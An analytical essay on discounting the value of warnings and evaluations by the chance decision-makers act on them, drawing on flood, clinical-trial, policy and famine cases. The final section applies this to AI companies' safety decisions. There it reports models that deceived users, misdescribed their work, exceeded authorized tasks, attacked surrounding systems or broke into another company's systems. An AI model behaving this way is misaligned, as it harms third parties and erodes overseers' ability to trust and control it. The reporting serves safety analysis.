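Some of the steps that lead to a response come long before the forecast. *Quantifying the benefits of flood risk management actions and advice*, a guide for English officials from Defra and the Environment Agency, lists nine steps by which a household comes to keep out a flood with removable barriers on its doors. The first three, which all come before a flood is forecast, are an awareness campaign, residents learning that their home is at risk, and residents buying the barriers. A warning to a household without barriers fails because the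 household lacks the means to act on it, even if the warning arrives quickly and the household firmly believes it.

### Flood warnings in England and Wales

Economists have discounted flood warnings in this way since the early 1990s. Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao (2006), in *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection*, trace the method to work published in 1991, including a set of values by Dennis Parker of Middlesex University. The formula is

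$$\text{FDA} = \text{PFA} \times R \times \text{PRA} \times \text{PHR} \times \text{PHE}$$

FDA is the flood damage that people avoid, and PFA is the damage they could avoid if everything went well. *R* is reliability, the share of the population at risk that gets a warning with enough time to act. PRA is the share of households available to respond, PHR the share able to respond, and PHE the share that respond effectively. The Environment Agency, which runs the warning service in England, later added coverage, the share of properties at risk that are offered the service.

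| Factor | Parker's values for homes, 1991 | Environment Agency values for all properties, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | – | 70% |
| Reliability | – | 65% |
| Availability | 55% | 64% |
| Ability | 75% | 80% |
| Effective response | 70% | 50% |
| Product | 29% | 12% |

The products are not directly comparable, because Parker gave no figure for reliability. Multiplying only the last three factors gives 29% with his values and 26% with the Environment Agency's, so on either set of values about a quarter of warnings issued in good time lead to effective action. The Environment Agency also assumed that people could avoid only 30% of flood damage even with a perfect response, which reduces the expected saving to 3.5% of the total. The model underpinned a £300 million investment strategy, according to *New insights into the benefits of flood warnings* (Parker, McCarthy and Tunstall, 2007).

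The formula can count the same failures twice if a factor is not defined as a share of the properties that passed the previous step. *Reliability in Flood Incident Management Planning* (von Lany, Barnes and colleagues, 2009) defines availability as the share of properties sent a warning that received it, which meets this condition. But it defines effective action as a share of all the properties that have the service. With the 2003 values, out of 100 flooded properties with the service, 65 would be sent a warning, 42 would receive it, 33 would be able to respond and 17 would respond effectively. An analyst who surveyed the area, found that 17% of serviced properties had responded effectively, and entered that figure as the last factor would conclude that fewer than 6 of the 100 had.

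Tunstall and her colleagues tested the model with a survey of flooded households and based most of the analysis on 341 homes where water had affected the building. Interviewers asked residents which of about 100 kinds of household item they had moved to safety and which the flood had damaged, and the team put prices on the answers. Only 38% of the households had received a warning, official or informal.

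The results did not fit the model well. It assumed that a household that responded effectively would save everything it could, but on average households saved 52% of the value at risk. Although 78% saved something, only 15% saved everything. When a response is partial, *r(z)* has to stand for the expected share of the gain that the decision-maker captures. The model also assumed that ill, disabled and elderly people would be unable to act. In simple comparisons, households with such members, or with only one resident, saved about the same proportion of their property as others, though in a regression illness and old age had some negative effect. The regressions explained only 12–13% of the variation in the proportion saved, so a product of a few factors is unlikely to predict what a particular household will do.

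Tunstall and colleagues therefore recommended a simpler calculation. Household contents make up 52% of potential damage on average, and residents can move 41% of those contents by value, so a warning could affect only 21% of the damage. Of households at risk, 38% receive a warning, and they save 55% of their movable contents if they have less than eight hours' notice and 71% if they have more. The expected saving is 4.5% of potential damage with the shorter notice and 5.8% with the longer, or £1,337 and £1,726 for a home facing £30,000 of damage.

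Even this is probably too high, because people also act without warnings. Warned households saved £2,373 on average and unwarned households saved £1,552. The difference of £821 is about a third of what the warned households saved. Tunstall and her colleagues suggest that this difference could be taken as the benefit of a warning. This fits the definition of *G(z)*, since the gain has to be measured against what people would have done otherwise. Cutting the estimates for the £30,000 home by two thirds would leave roughly £460 and £600. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of warnings, because warned households were more likely to have been through a flood before, and experienced households save more anyway.

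The survey also found negative covariance between receiving a warning and benefiting from it. Warnings made a statistically significant difference only to households with no previous experience of flooding inside the home. Yet 55% of experienced households had received a warning, against 30% of the others. Forecasters find it hardest to issue warnings for places that seldom flood, which is where residents need them most. A calculation that applies the average warning rate of 38% to every household therefore overstates what the warnings achieve.

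Based on the social research, a review for the Environment Agency similarly recommended that the service ask how to encourage effective responses instead of how to warn lots of people.

### Lead time and response time

A forecast's lead time is the interval between the warning and the event. The response time is how long the decision-maker needs to receive the warning, decide what to do and put a defence in place. If the response time is longer than the lead time, the defence arrives too late.

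In the flood survey, households with less than eight hours' notice saved £990 less than those with more, or about two thirds as much. The sample was small and the savings varied enormously, but residents also most often said that a longer warning would have helped them save more. Households can get less notice than the forecaster gives. The Environment Agency measured notice from when it issued its last warning, but a message passed on by a local flood warden arrives later, and anyone who receives it at work still has to get home. Doubt can then delay residents further. One in Wraysbury, on the Thames, left everything in the outbuildings because the water seemed certain to stop rising. Another, in Halstead in Essex, asked for sandbags in the middle of the night, and they came too late. Delay at the early steps therefore lowers the chance of success at the last one, which is another reason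 to make each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps.

Suppose the AI agency needs three months to check a forecast, nine to get the money and six to install the defence. A warning a year before the attack would then be too late, because the response takes 18 months. If the finance ministry approved the money in advance, the response would take nine months and the same warning would be in time.

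A late response does more harm than no response if the agency has already paid. That is why the forecast's value fell from 4.6 to 0.6 in the earlier example, where half of the defences came too late. If the agency could tell in advance which responses would be too late, and saved its money in those cases, the value would fall only to 2.3. Timing therefore belongs in *r* only when a decision-maker who is too late spends nothing. Otherwise it belongs in the gain. With *q* for the chance that the defence is ready in time, the value to the agency is

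$$V = 0.17 \times r \times (47.1\,q - 20)$$

At *r* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.5, this is only 0.15. If *q* is below 0.425, the expression in brackets is negative and the agency does better by ignoring the warning.

Forecasters can often give earlier warnings only by accepting more mistakes. Tunstall and her colleagues note that flood warnings generally become less reliable as the lead time grows. Suppose a second team warns the agency earlier than the original team, but catches only 60% of real threats and gives false warnings in 12% of other cases. If every defence were ready in time, its forecasts would be worth 2.6 and the original team's 4.6. But suppose the agency acts on both teams' forecasts, and can install the defence in time for 90% of attacks with the earlier warning but only 50% with the later one. The second team's forecasts are then worth 2.0 and the original team's 0.6, so the less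 accurate forecasts are worth about three times as much.

### Adjusting the value of a clinical trial

Health economists face the same problem with clinical trials, because many doctors keep prescribing a treatment after a trial shows that another is better. *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) proposes an implementation-adjusted expected value of sample information (EVSI). This is the expected benefit if the trial is run and doctors prescribe as they would afterwards, minus the expected benefit with present evidence and present prescribing.

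Their example is a trial of two chemotherapy combinations for advanced lung cancer, one containing cisplatin and the other carboplatin, with 450 patients on each. On the existing evidence, cisplatin was slightly cheaper and slightly more effective, but it had only a 58% chance of being the better value. Doctors prescribed each to about half of the 5,680 patients who became eligible each year. Andronis and Barton simulated 1,000 possible results of the trial and ran their cost-effectiveness model 1,000 times on each to find which drug would look better and by how much. They valued a year of life in full health at £30,000.

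If every doctor switched at once to whichever drug did better in the trial, the trial would be worth £25.0 million over five years. Andronis and Barton assumed instead that the better drug's share of prescriptions would rise by five percentage points a year, from 50% to 75%, which reduces the trial's value to £8.0 million. A funder asked to pay £10 million for the trial would expect a net gain of £15 million if doctors switched at once, but a net loss of almost £2 million if they switched gradually.

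The table gives Andronis and Barton's figures for the expected benefit to all patients, in millions of pounds. The 32% found by dividing 8.0 by 25.0 is not the response rate *r* in the discount formula, because the default was a mistake. On the existing evidence, every patient should have been getting cisplatin, but only half were.

| Prescribing | Existing evidence | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|---|
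| As at present | 284.1 | 284.1 |
| Improved, rising to 75% for the better drug | 286.3 | 292.1 |
| Every patient gets the better drug | 293.1 | 318.1 |

EVSI is the difference along the bottom row, £25.0 million. Moving every patient to cisplatin on the existing evidence would be worth £9.0 million, which is *D*, the loss from the mistaken default. The possible gain over present practice is therefore £34.0 million. The £8.0 million is 24% of that, which is about what the assumed change in prescribing implies, since doctors close half of the gap between 50% and 100% by the end of the fifth year but only about a quarter of it on average over the five years.

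The middle row shows how much of the £8.0 million comes from the information. If prescribing improved at the same pace without a trial, the benefit would rise by £2.2 million, because more patients would get the drug that already looked better. The trial adds another £5.8 million. Andronis and Barton credit the full £8.0 million to the trial because they assume that prescribing would otherwise stay as it was. That is fair if only a new trial would persuade doctors to change. But if a letter summarising the existing evidence would work as well, the funder could get the £2.2 million benefit for the cost of the letter.

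The recommendation depends on the assumed response. If the winner's share reached 85% instead of 75%, the trial would be worth £11.4 million, enough to justify a price of £10 million. At 95% it would be worth £14.7 million, well short of £25.0 million because the change is gradual. If the results stayed useful for ten years rather than five, the adjusted value would be £14.3 million.

Andronis and Barton assume the same rise in uptake whether the trial finds a large difference between the drugs or a tiny one. If doctors respond more readily to a large difference, the covariance between response and gain is positive and the £8.0 million is too low. An earlier model by Willan and Eckermann, which Andronis and Barton discuss, lets uptake depend on the strength of the evidence, so that a larger trial can be worth more partly because more doctors believe it. (A forecast can likewise alter the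 chance that anyone responds to it, a complication that needs separate treatment.)

All these adjustments depend on *r*, which is a guess. Andronis and Barton based their uptake figures on discussions with experts in commissioning cancer treatment, and they admit that any estimate of future uptake is essentially a guess. They point out that the unadjusted calculation already depends on other uncertain figures, such as how many years the results will be useful. Leaving *r* out also requires a guess, because it assumes that everyone responds at once. Andronis and Barton suggest looking at how quickly doctors took up earlier treatments, and there are comparable records of how often officials act on evidence and warnings.

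## How often decision-makers act on evidence and warnings

Researchers have counted how often decision-makers respond to evidence in some kinds of decision. Most of this work covers public officials who received research findings, and there are also case studies of aid agencies that received famine warnings. None of the decisions involved AI, but they give some idea of how large the response probability *r* can be and what it depends on.

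### Adoption and caused adoption

Most studies report an adoption rate, the share of decision-makers who did what the evidence or warning recommended. This is usually higher than *r* because some of them would have done the same without the information. In the English and Welsh flood survey, for example, households that received no warning still saved about two thirds as much as those that received one.

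To estimate *r*, an analyst needs a similar group of decision-makers who did not get the information. If *A*₁ is the share who act with the information and *A*₀ the share who act without it, then

$$r = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of decision-makers who act because of the information, and the bottom is the share who would not otherwise have acted, whose decisions it could therefore change. Suppose 40% of agencies buy a defence after a warning and 30% of similar agencies buy it without one. The warning caused only 10 percentage points of the 40% adoption rate, so *r* is 10/70, or about 14%. The formula assumes that the information does not put anyone off acting.

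### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured both shares in a randomised experiment. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized Brazilian municipalities attended a training convention run by the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that many of them already trusted. The researchers picked 881 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor described several trials in which such letters had increased tax payments, showed the mayors a template and gave them a printed summary.

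Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of officials said their municipality used tax reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and those who did may have been keener on new policies than the rest. The researchers therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, and scaled up the difference to allow for the low attendance. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminders as often as the control group, *r* for attending is 10.3/68.3, or about 15%. For the invitation alone, the increase is about 4 points and *r* is about 6%. Something like the higher figure suits a forecaster who can count on half an hour with the decision-maker, and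 the lower figure suits one who can only send an email.

The 95% confidence interval for the 10.3-point increase runs from about zero to 21, so the *r* of 15% could be anything from zero to 30%. The mayors were probably not just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear, since tax officials in the same municipalities reported almost the same increase. The session also did not affect the use of electronic procurement, which it had not covered.

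Hjort and colleagues can't be sure what the mayors responded to. Some may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, or been prompted to think about tax collection. A recommendation from a trusted organisation might have worked as well without any research findings. If so, the 15% is the effect of good advice, and a funder could not assume that paying for better research would increase it.

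Tax reminders were also easy to adopt, because a mayor can order them without asking anyone else, the letters cost little, and they bring in money. Hjort and colleagues warn that policies with higher costs or more political risk may not spread as easily.

### Tested letters in US cities

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies behavioural science to public services, helped city departments test letters, emails and other messages. One trial, for instance, compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had used any of the tested versions since its trial.

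Cities had done so in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. That rate is low given how many obstacles the projects had already cleared. City staff had helped design the messages, legal and communications teams had approved them, and sending them cost little. Staff had also received and understood the results. Of the 15 who mentioned them to the researchers years later, 14 remembered them correctly.

The trial results made little difference overall. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a statistically significant positive effect and 25% of the others, so *r* is only about 7% with the others as the comparison group. It mattered much more whether the city had already been sending that kind of message before the trial. If it had, it adopted the new version 67% of the time, whereas cities kept sending messages introduced by the trial only 12% of the time.

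The published percentages can be broken down further, to give the number of trials in each category and the number that led to adoption.

| | No significant benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent a message | 5 of 11 (45%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Message was new | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| All trials | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |

Where cities already sent a message, they seem to have paid attention to the results, and *r* is about 80%. Where the message was new, they kept only one of the 23 that had clearly worked. The overall 7% averages these two very different kinds of decision, so it isn't a good estimate for either. However, the 80% comes from only 21 trials, and weak results can also affect decisions. A department that would otherwise have used the new wording may have dropped it after seeing that it made no difference, which would make the gap between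 the two columns larger than the effect of good results alone.

DellaVigna and colleagues also calculated that if the cities had adopted every message with a positive effect, the outcomes they were trying to improve, such as the share of people paying a bill on time, would have risen by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The actual improvement was 0.89 points, a third of the possible benefit. Cities obtained 71% of the possible benefit of messages they already sent, but only 13% of the possible benefit of new ones, which accounted for about two thirds of the total possible benefit. An analyst needs gain-weighted rates like these for the discount, but these count the benefit of every adopted message, including any that the city would have adopted whatever the trial found, so they are not caused rates.

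The researchers attribute the gap in adoption between changes to existing messages and new messages to organisational inertia. A city that sends a yearly tax notice already has a budget, a member of staff and a date for it, so only the wording has to change. A new message is sent again only if somebody decides to send it. Cities that did not adopt a new message had almost always sent nothing after the trial. Printing costs do not explain the gap, because it was just as wide for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities do not explain it either, because it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

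The researchers also asked city officials what would help them adopt successful messages. The officials included those responsible for 25 trials with good results that had led to no change, and 45 from elsewhere. Both groups said it would help most if senior decision-makers made adoption a higher priority, ahead of money, staff and training. They rated reminders and stronger evidence as the least helpful.

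DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar units, to predict the results. On average they guessed an adoption rate of 32%, close to the true 27%. But they expected a pre-existing message to make a difference of only 11 percentage points, and the actual difference was 55. The government workers among them guessed 22. Andronis and Barton's method of consulting experts may therefore give a reasonable overall figure for *r* but mislead about which decisions it applies to.

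The count leaves out some responses. In 22% of trials, officials said the project had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or run further trials of their own. They were more likely to say so when the result was statistically significant. DellaVigna and colleagues treat these self-reports as exploratory.

### Adoption rates from other studies

DellaVigna and colleagues list adoption rates from other research, which range from zero to 54%. None of ten sites of a US car rental company adopted a pricing method that had done well in a test. Of 132 football makers in Pakistan, 14% adopted a more efficient way of making the balls. Indian textile plants were still using 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier. Of 41 innovations funded by the US aid agency, 24% reached more than a million people. Of 633 policies that China tried out in some regions,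 54% became national policy.

It would be a mistake to use the average of these rates as *r*. The 36% for the Brazilian experiment is roughly the share of municipalities that were using reminders at the end, but about a third of the control group also used them, so most of the 36% was not due to the session. The other rates may have the same problem. For example, China's government may have chosen to test policies it already intended to adopt, in which case many of the 54% would have become national policy without a test.

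The cases that researchers can study are also a selected group. Cities in the US study had volunteered to run trials, and another 27 trials ended before producing a result. The Brazilian mayors had travelled to a training convention. People who seek out evidence are probably more likely to use it, so the rates in these studies are probably too high to apply to forecasts that decision-makers did not request. DellaVigna and colleagues did avoid one common selection problem, because they had records of every trial the team completed, including the failures.

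### How officials change their beliefs

Decision-makers usually have to believe a forecast before they act on it, and two experiments measured this step separately. Before the reminder-letter study, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their municipality. The officials were then given tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, which they could spend to see the results of a real trial. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and those who saw the results generally moved their estimates towards the trial's findings.

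About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all. If the same were true of threat forecasts, *r* could be at most about 75%, even if every other step succeeded. But the officials had only a few minutes to think, and some may have had good reasons to doubt that a trial in Jamaica or Michigan applied to their town.

The rest moved only part of the way, but that may still be enough for them to act. In the agency example, an official who moves 27% of the way from 10% to 47.1% will cross the 20% threshold and buy the defence. But if the warning only just justifies a response, an official who moves 27% of the way will do nothing.

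In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. The participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme, saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had expected, and then assigned probabilities again. They gave more weight to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. A 95% interval based on their final beliefs would have been 31% narrower than if they had updated correctly from the same starting beliefs.

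The policymakers in the sample began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. DellaVigna and colleagues found signs of similar certainty in US cities. In their model, a city weighs what it already believed about a message against the trial result, and they estimate that it gives the result a weight of only 13% for a typical trial. They note that a model in which cities give the result no weight fits the data slightly better.

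It is unclear whether the preference for good news would make officials discount a warning. The experiment concerned programmes that participants might have hoped would succeed, whereas a threat forecast is bad news about the world. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and didn't find it.

People in both studies gave too little weight to precision. Officials in Brazil gave larger trials more weight, but not as much as the difference in size justified. One trial was about 11 times as large as another and should have had about 11 times the influence relative to their prior beliefs, but it had only 1.8 times as much. Readers of threat forecasts who behave like this will respond almost as readily to a poor forecasting team as to a good one. Vivalt and Coville found that people came closer to the correct response when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent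 confidence intervals.

### Famine warnings in Somalia

The United Nations declared a famine in southern Somalia in July 2011, after 11 months of warnings from FEWS NET, a famine forecasting network funded by the US government, and a Somali unit managed by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In March 2011, four months before the declaration, they specifically warned of famine. FEWS NET describes the warnings in *When early warning is not enough* (2012) and considers them notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality compared with those before earlier food crises.

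Aid agencies and donors did very little until the famine declaration, and about 258,000 people died. In *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, Bailey (2012) describes the humanitarian system as dormant while the warnings accumulated, and argues that earlier action could have protected livelihoods and prevented the slide into starvation.

ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia*, a summary of published research from a network of nutrition specialists, lists five things agencies needed for a timely response but lacked: presence in the area, access to the people affected, enough money, enough operational capacity, and legal protection. Anti-terrorism laws restricted the aid that could go to areas controlled by armed groups, and donor governments had political aims that conflicted with a fast response. A more accurate forecast would not have removed any of these obstacles. FEWS NET likewise blames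 a lack of incentives for early action and expects preventable emergencies to continue however good the warnings are.

Some of the delay came from waiting for more certainty. *A dangerous delay*, a briefing on the same drought across the Horn of Africa, recommends that agencies act on early warnings before they are certain. An agency that waits for a famine declaration is in effect acting only when the probability of famine is close to 100%. If early food aid costs little compared with the losses it prevents, the right threshold is far lower.

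The response to the 2017 drought was different. Donors, aid agencies and governments in the region had adopted a "no regrets" approach, under which they increased aid before any formal declaration and let field offices make more of the decisions. Humanitarian organisations credit this approach with saving many lives. By late 2022 the region was in another severe drought, and aid agencies complained that more than a year of warnings had again led to too little early action. The same kind of warning for the same region led to different responses, depending on what donors had agreed in advance and whether they kept to it.

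These cases do not give a value for *r*. The 2011 famine drew so many reviews because the response failed. If agencies act on eight of every ten correct warnings and prevent those eight famines, and researchers write only about the other two, every case in the literature will be a failure even though *r* is 80%. A fair estimate would need a list of all the warnings issued over some period, including the false ones, and a record of what donors did after each.

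Funding figures can also make a warning seem more effective than it was. *The mathematics of crisis*, an article by the aid organisation CARE about a later emergency in Somalia, reports that donors had provided 12% of the money needed when agencies published a warning report, 17% a week later, and eventually 30%. The report may not have caused this increase, because the share of an appeal that donors have paid tends to rise over time anyway, and there was no similar appeal without a report to compare it with.

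### Practitioners' accounts of unused forecasts

The British government and the US intelligence community have both run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events, and later closed them. The closures are weak evidence about *r*, because an organisation can close a useful market to save money or keep one open for years without consulting it. People who worked on such projects have described why forecasts went unused, but these are personal accounts, with no control group or count of the decisions at stake.

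A former senior adviser at the UK Treasury, who now runs a forecasting organisation, says most officials asked about large forecasting reports reply that they have no time to read them, and some have never heard of the platforms involved. If an adviser puts a probability into a paper for a minister, other officials may remove it for being too technical. The former adviser mainly complains that forecasters spend weeks refining questions no decision-maker has asked, when officials want help working out which questions matter.

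The founder of a company that has supplied internal prediction markets since 2006 gives a different explanation. The company has worked with more than 150 firms, government agencies and think tanks. The founder says those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the results, and never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Some of the ignored forecasts were about product demand, launch dates and budget overruns, which managers had to make decisions about. According to the founder, acting on them would have required someone to admit a mistake or give up some control.

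Both people have an interest in their explanation. A supplier of forecasting software would prefer to blame its customers' culture, and someone who trains officials would like funders to spend more on training. They may still be right, since they have seen far more of these projects than any researcher. The founder's account also agrees with the US study, where officials said that their superiors' priorities mattered more than the strength of the evidence.

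The two explanations affect the discount differently. A forecast that bears on nobody's decision has no EVSI to discount. For instance, a prediction market might forecast which company will win a takeover battle when a large shareholder needs to know how each outcome would affect the share price. If the forecast does bear on a decision and managers ignore it, the problem is a low *r*. Better questions would solve only the first problem.

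An analyst who confuses the share of forecasts used with *r* will discount for irrelevant forecasts twice. Suppose an organisation receives 100 forecasts, of which 20 justify a change, and makes five changes as a result. It used 5% of the forecasts, but *r* is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The other 80 forecasts already have an EVSI of zero, so multiplying the EVSI of the 20 by 5% instead of 25% would make the whole set look worth a fifth of its true value.

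### A range for *r*

The table gives rough ranges for *r* by type of decision. These are judgements based on the cases above, and the evidence for the last two rows is much weaker.

| Type of decision | Evidence | Range for *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the details of something the organisation already does, with its staff involved in the research | US cities that already sent a message: 90% adopted after good results, 45% after weak ones | 0.4–0.8 |
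| Starting something new and cheap, after hearing the case in person | Mayors who attended the session: about 15%, with an interval from 0 to 30%. US cities adopted 12% of new messages | 0.05–0.3 |
| Starting something new and cheap, after receiving only an invitation or a report | Mayors who were invited: about 6% | 0–0.1 |
| An expensive response that needs several organisations, with no money or plan arranged | Somalia in 2011; no measured rate | 0–0.15 |
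| An expensive response with the money and the trigger agreed beforehand | The 2017 drought; no measured rate | 0.1–0.6 |

The top of the first range is about the 80% estimated for US cities that already sent a message. The bottom is close to the simple 45-point difference between good and weak results, which allows for the small sample and for the cities having volunteered. The estimate for expensive responses without a plan assumes that officials who seldom start something cheap will not start something expensive more often. A large enough threat could be an exception, because it may get the attention of senior people who would not look at a letter about sewer bills.

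The range in the last row is wide because it depends on an analogy. Agreeing the money and the trigger in advance makes an emergency response more like an organisation's existing routine, so *r* should be higher than for a new measure. But donors can abandon an agreement under pressure, as they seem to have done by 2022, so *r* should be lower than for a change of wording.

For the agency deciding whether to spend 20 on a defence, which row applies matters more than where the agency falls within that row's range. The original team's forecast has an EVSI of 4.6. If the agency has no money set aside, the forecast is worth between 0 and about 0.7. If the finance ministry has already agreed to pay after a warning, it is worth between about 0.5 and 2.8.

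Several facts about a case can justify a higher or lower estimate within its range. The most useful one to check is whether a named person already has the job of responding and a manager who expects them to do it. Staff turnover may also matter. US cities adopted 33% of messages when at least one of the original staff was still in the department and 19% when they had all left, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The estimate should be higher if the organisation asked for the forecast or can act without anybody else's permission, and lower if acting would harm the person who responds politically or financially.

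Short deadlines are another reason to use a lower estimate. The Brazilian researchers counted any municipality that was using reminders 15 to 24 months after the session, and the US researchers allowed two to six years. If an agency has only six months to act on a warning, some of the responses these studies counted would have come too late.

The best evidence of how often a particular organisation acts on warnings is its own record. An analyst could list the warnings it has received over the past few years, mark those that called for a change, and find out what it did about each one and what it had already planned to do. Even 20 warnings that called for a change would help. If the organisation had acted on two of them, an *r* of 0.5 would be very hard to defend, whichever row of the table seemed to fit.

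## What AI threat forecasts and evaluations have changed

The estimates of *r* so far come from decisions unrelated to AI. By the end of 2026, there were enough decisions about AI to compare with them. AI companies had delayed or restricted several models. The US government had started one new programme and refused to slow the industry down. Maintainers of widely used software had received thousands of reports of flaws found by AI models.

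In each case, an analyst who wants to tell whether information changed a decision needs to know what people learned and what they would have done anyway. A company that tightens security after an incident may prevent the next one, but its response is poor evidence that it would have acted on a forecast or a bad test result.

### OpenAI's response to its own tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In early August 2026, tests of an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, suggested that it might belong at the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it "cannot rule out" this. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

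OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further tests Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into attacks. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model it had given that rating.

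OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited its strongest cyber features to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the released version refuses to write demonstration attacks and that businesses can't use it until an administrator turns it on.

Some of these limits would probably have come anyway. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, and Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* mentions access programmes for security work that OpenAI had started earlier in the year. Without the tests, OpenAI would therefore have released the model with somewhat better safeguards and perhaps some restricted features. The tests are more likely to have caused the delay and the pause in internal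 work, because OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards during development at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model because of its cyber capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how long the delay was without knowing the original release date.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI says it drew on the incident when designing the model's safeguards. A company that has just been publicly embarrassed may act on a test result that it would otherwise have argued away, so an *r* estimated from this case may be too high for times without such an incident.

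Unlike the aid agencies in Somalia in 2011, OpenAI acted before it was sure, pausing work when it could not rule out the Critical level. The first result also had some value because it led OpenAI to run more tests.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer because OpenAI's original plan is on record. The company planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on how it described its work to users.

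OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The original release was planned for October, so customers got a new model between two and a half and seven weeks late, depending on the exact date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the replacement's skill at office work but not its results on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, so the delay is easier to measure than any gain in safety.

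The tests probably caused most of the delay, but other factors may have contributed. OpenAI had paused some of its training about a week earlier, after a second incident, and its chief executive had joined calls that month for slower AI development. OpenAI might also have held the model back for commercial reasons, since a model that misreports its own work is a worse product. However, Jain's explanation was specific to what the tests had measured. OpenAI also released a successor within weeks, which looks more like a response to one model's faults than a general decision to slow down.

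If commercial reasons did play a part, the case is weaker evidence about threats that customers would not notice. A company loses sales when its model gives users a false account of its work, but far fewer when the model helps someone attack a stranger, so the company's *r* for that kind of test result could be lower.

Shelving the model also addressed only its release. The standard Jain described was for models that go to users, but the July and September incidents happened while OpenAI was testing and training models. Making those stages safer required different measures.

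### Pauses that followed incidents

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back one large training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Competition evidently does not always prevent a two-week pause, even when both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public.

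At that point, OpenAI reduced the number of connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, but kept some for logging and similar purposes, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. In September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. When it resumed on 1 October, it cut off the models' internet access.

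The incidents caused the pauses, and tests then helped to decide how training would resume. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened the network. If it had found and fixed them all before September, it might have avoided the second pause.

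OpenAI also built a new test from the July incident. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running at the time and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. A result of 56% before July would have been a strong warning with an obvious response. To estimate *r*, an analyst would need to know whether OpenAI would have acted on that warning without having seen an incident, which can't be determined from the record.

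### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy to decide what to do about dangerous capabilities. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported the change, and its title suggests that the reason was competition rather than new evidence about threats.

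The rewrite matters because such a pledge is meant to raise *r* before a bad test result arrives. If Anthropic would have kept its old pledge 60% of the time, and has a significant lead 30% of the time, then *r*, the probability that it pauses when a test calls for it, falls from 0.6 to 0.18. A test whose only use is to trigger a pause loses 70% of its value, even though it is just as accurate. But if Anthropic would never have kept the old pledge, *r* was already zero and the rewrite only made this clear.

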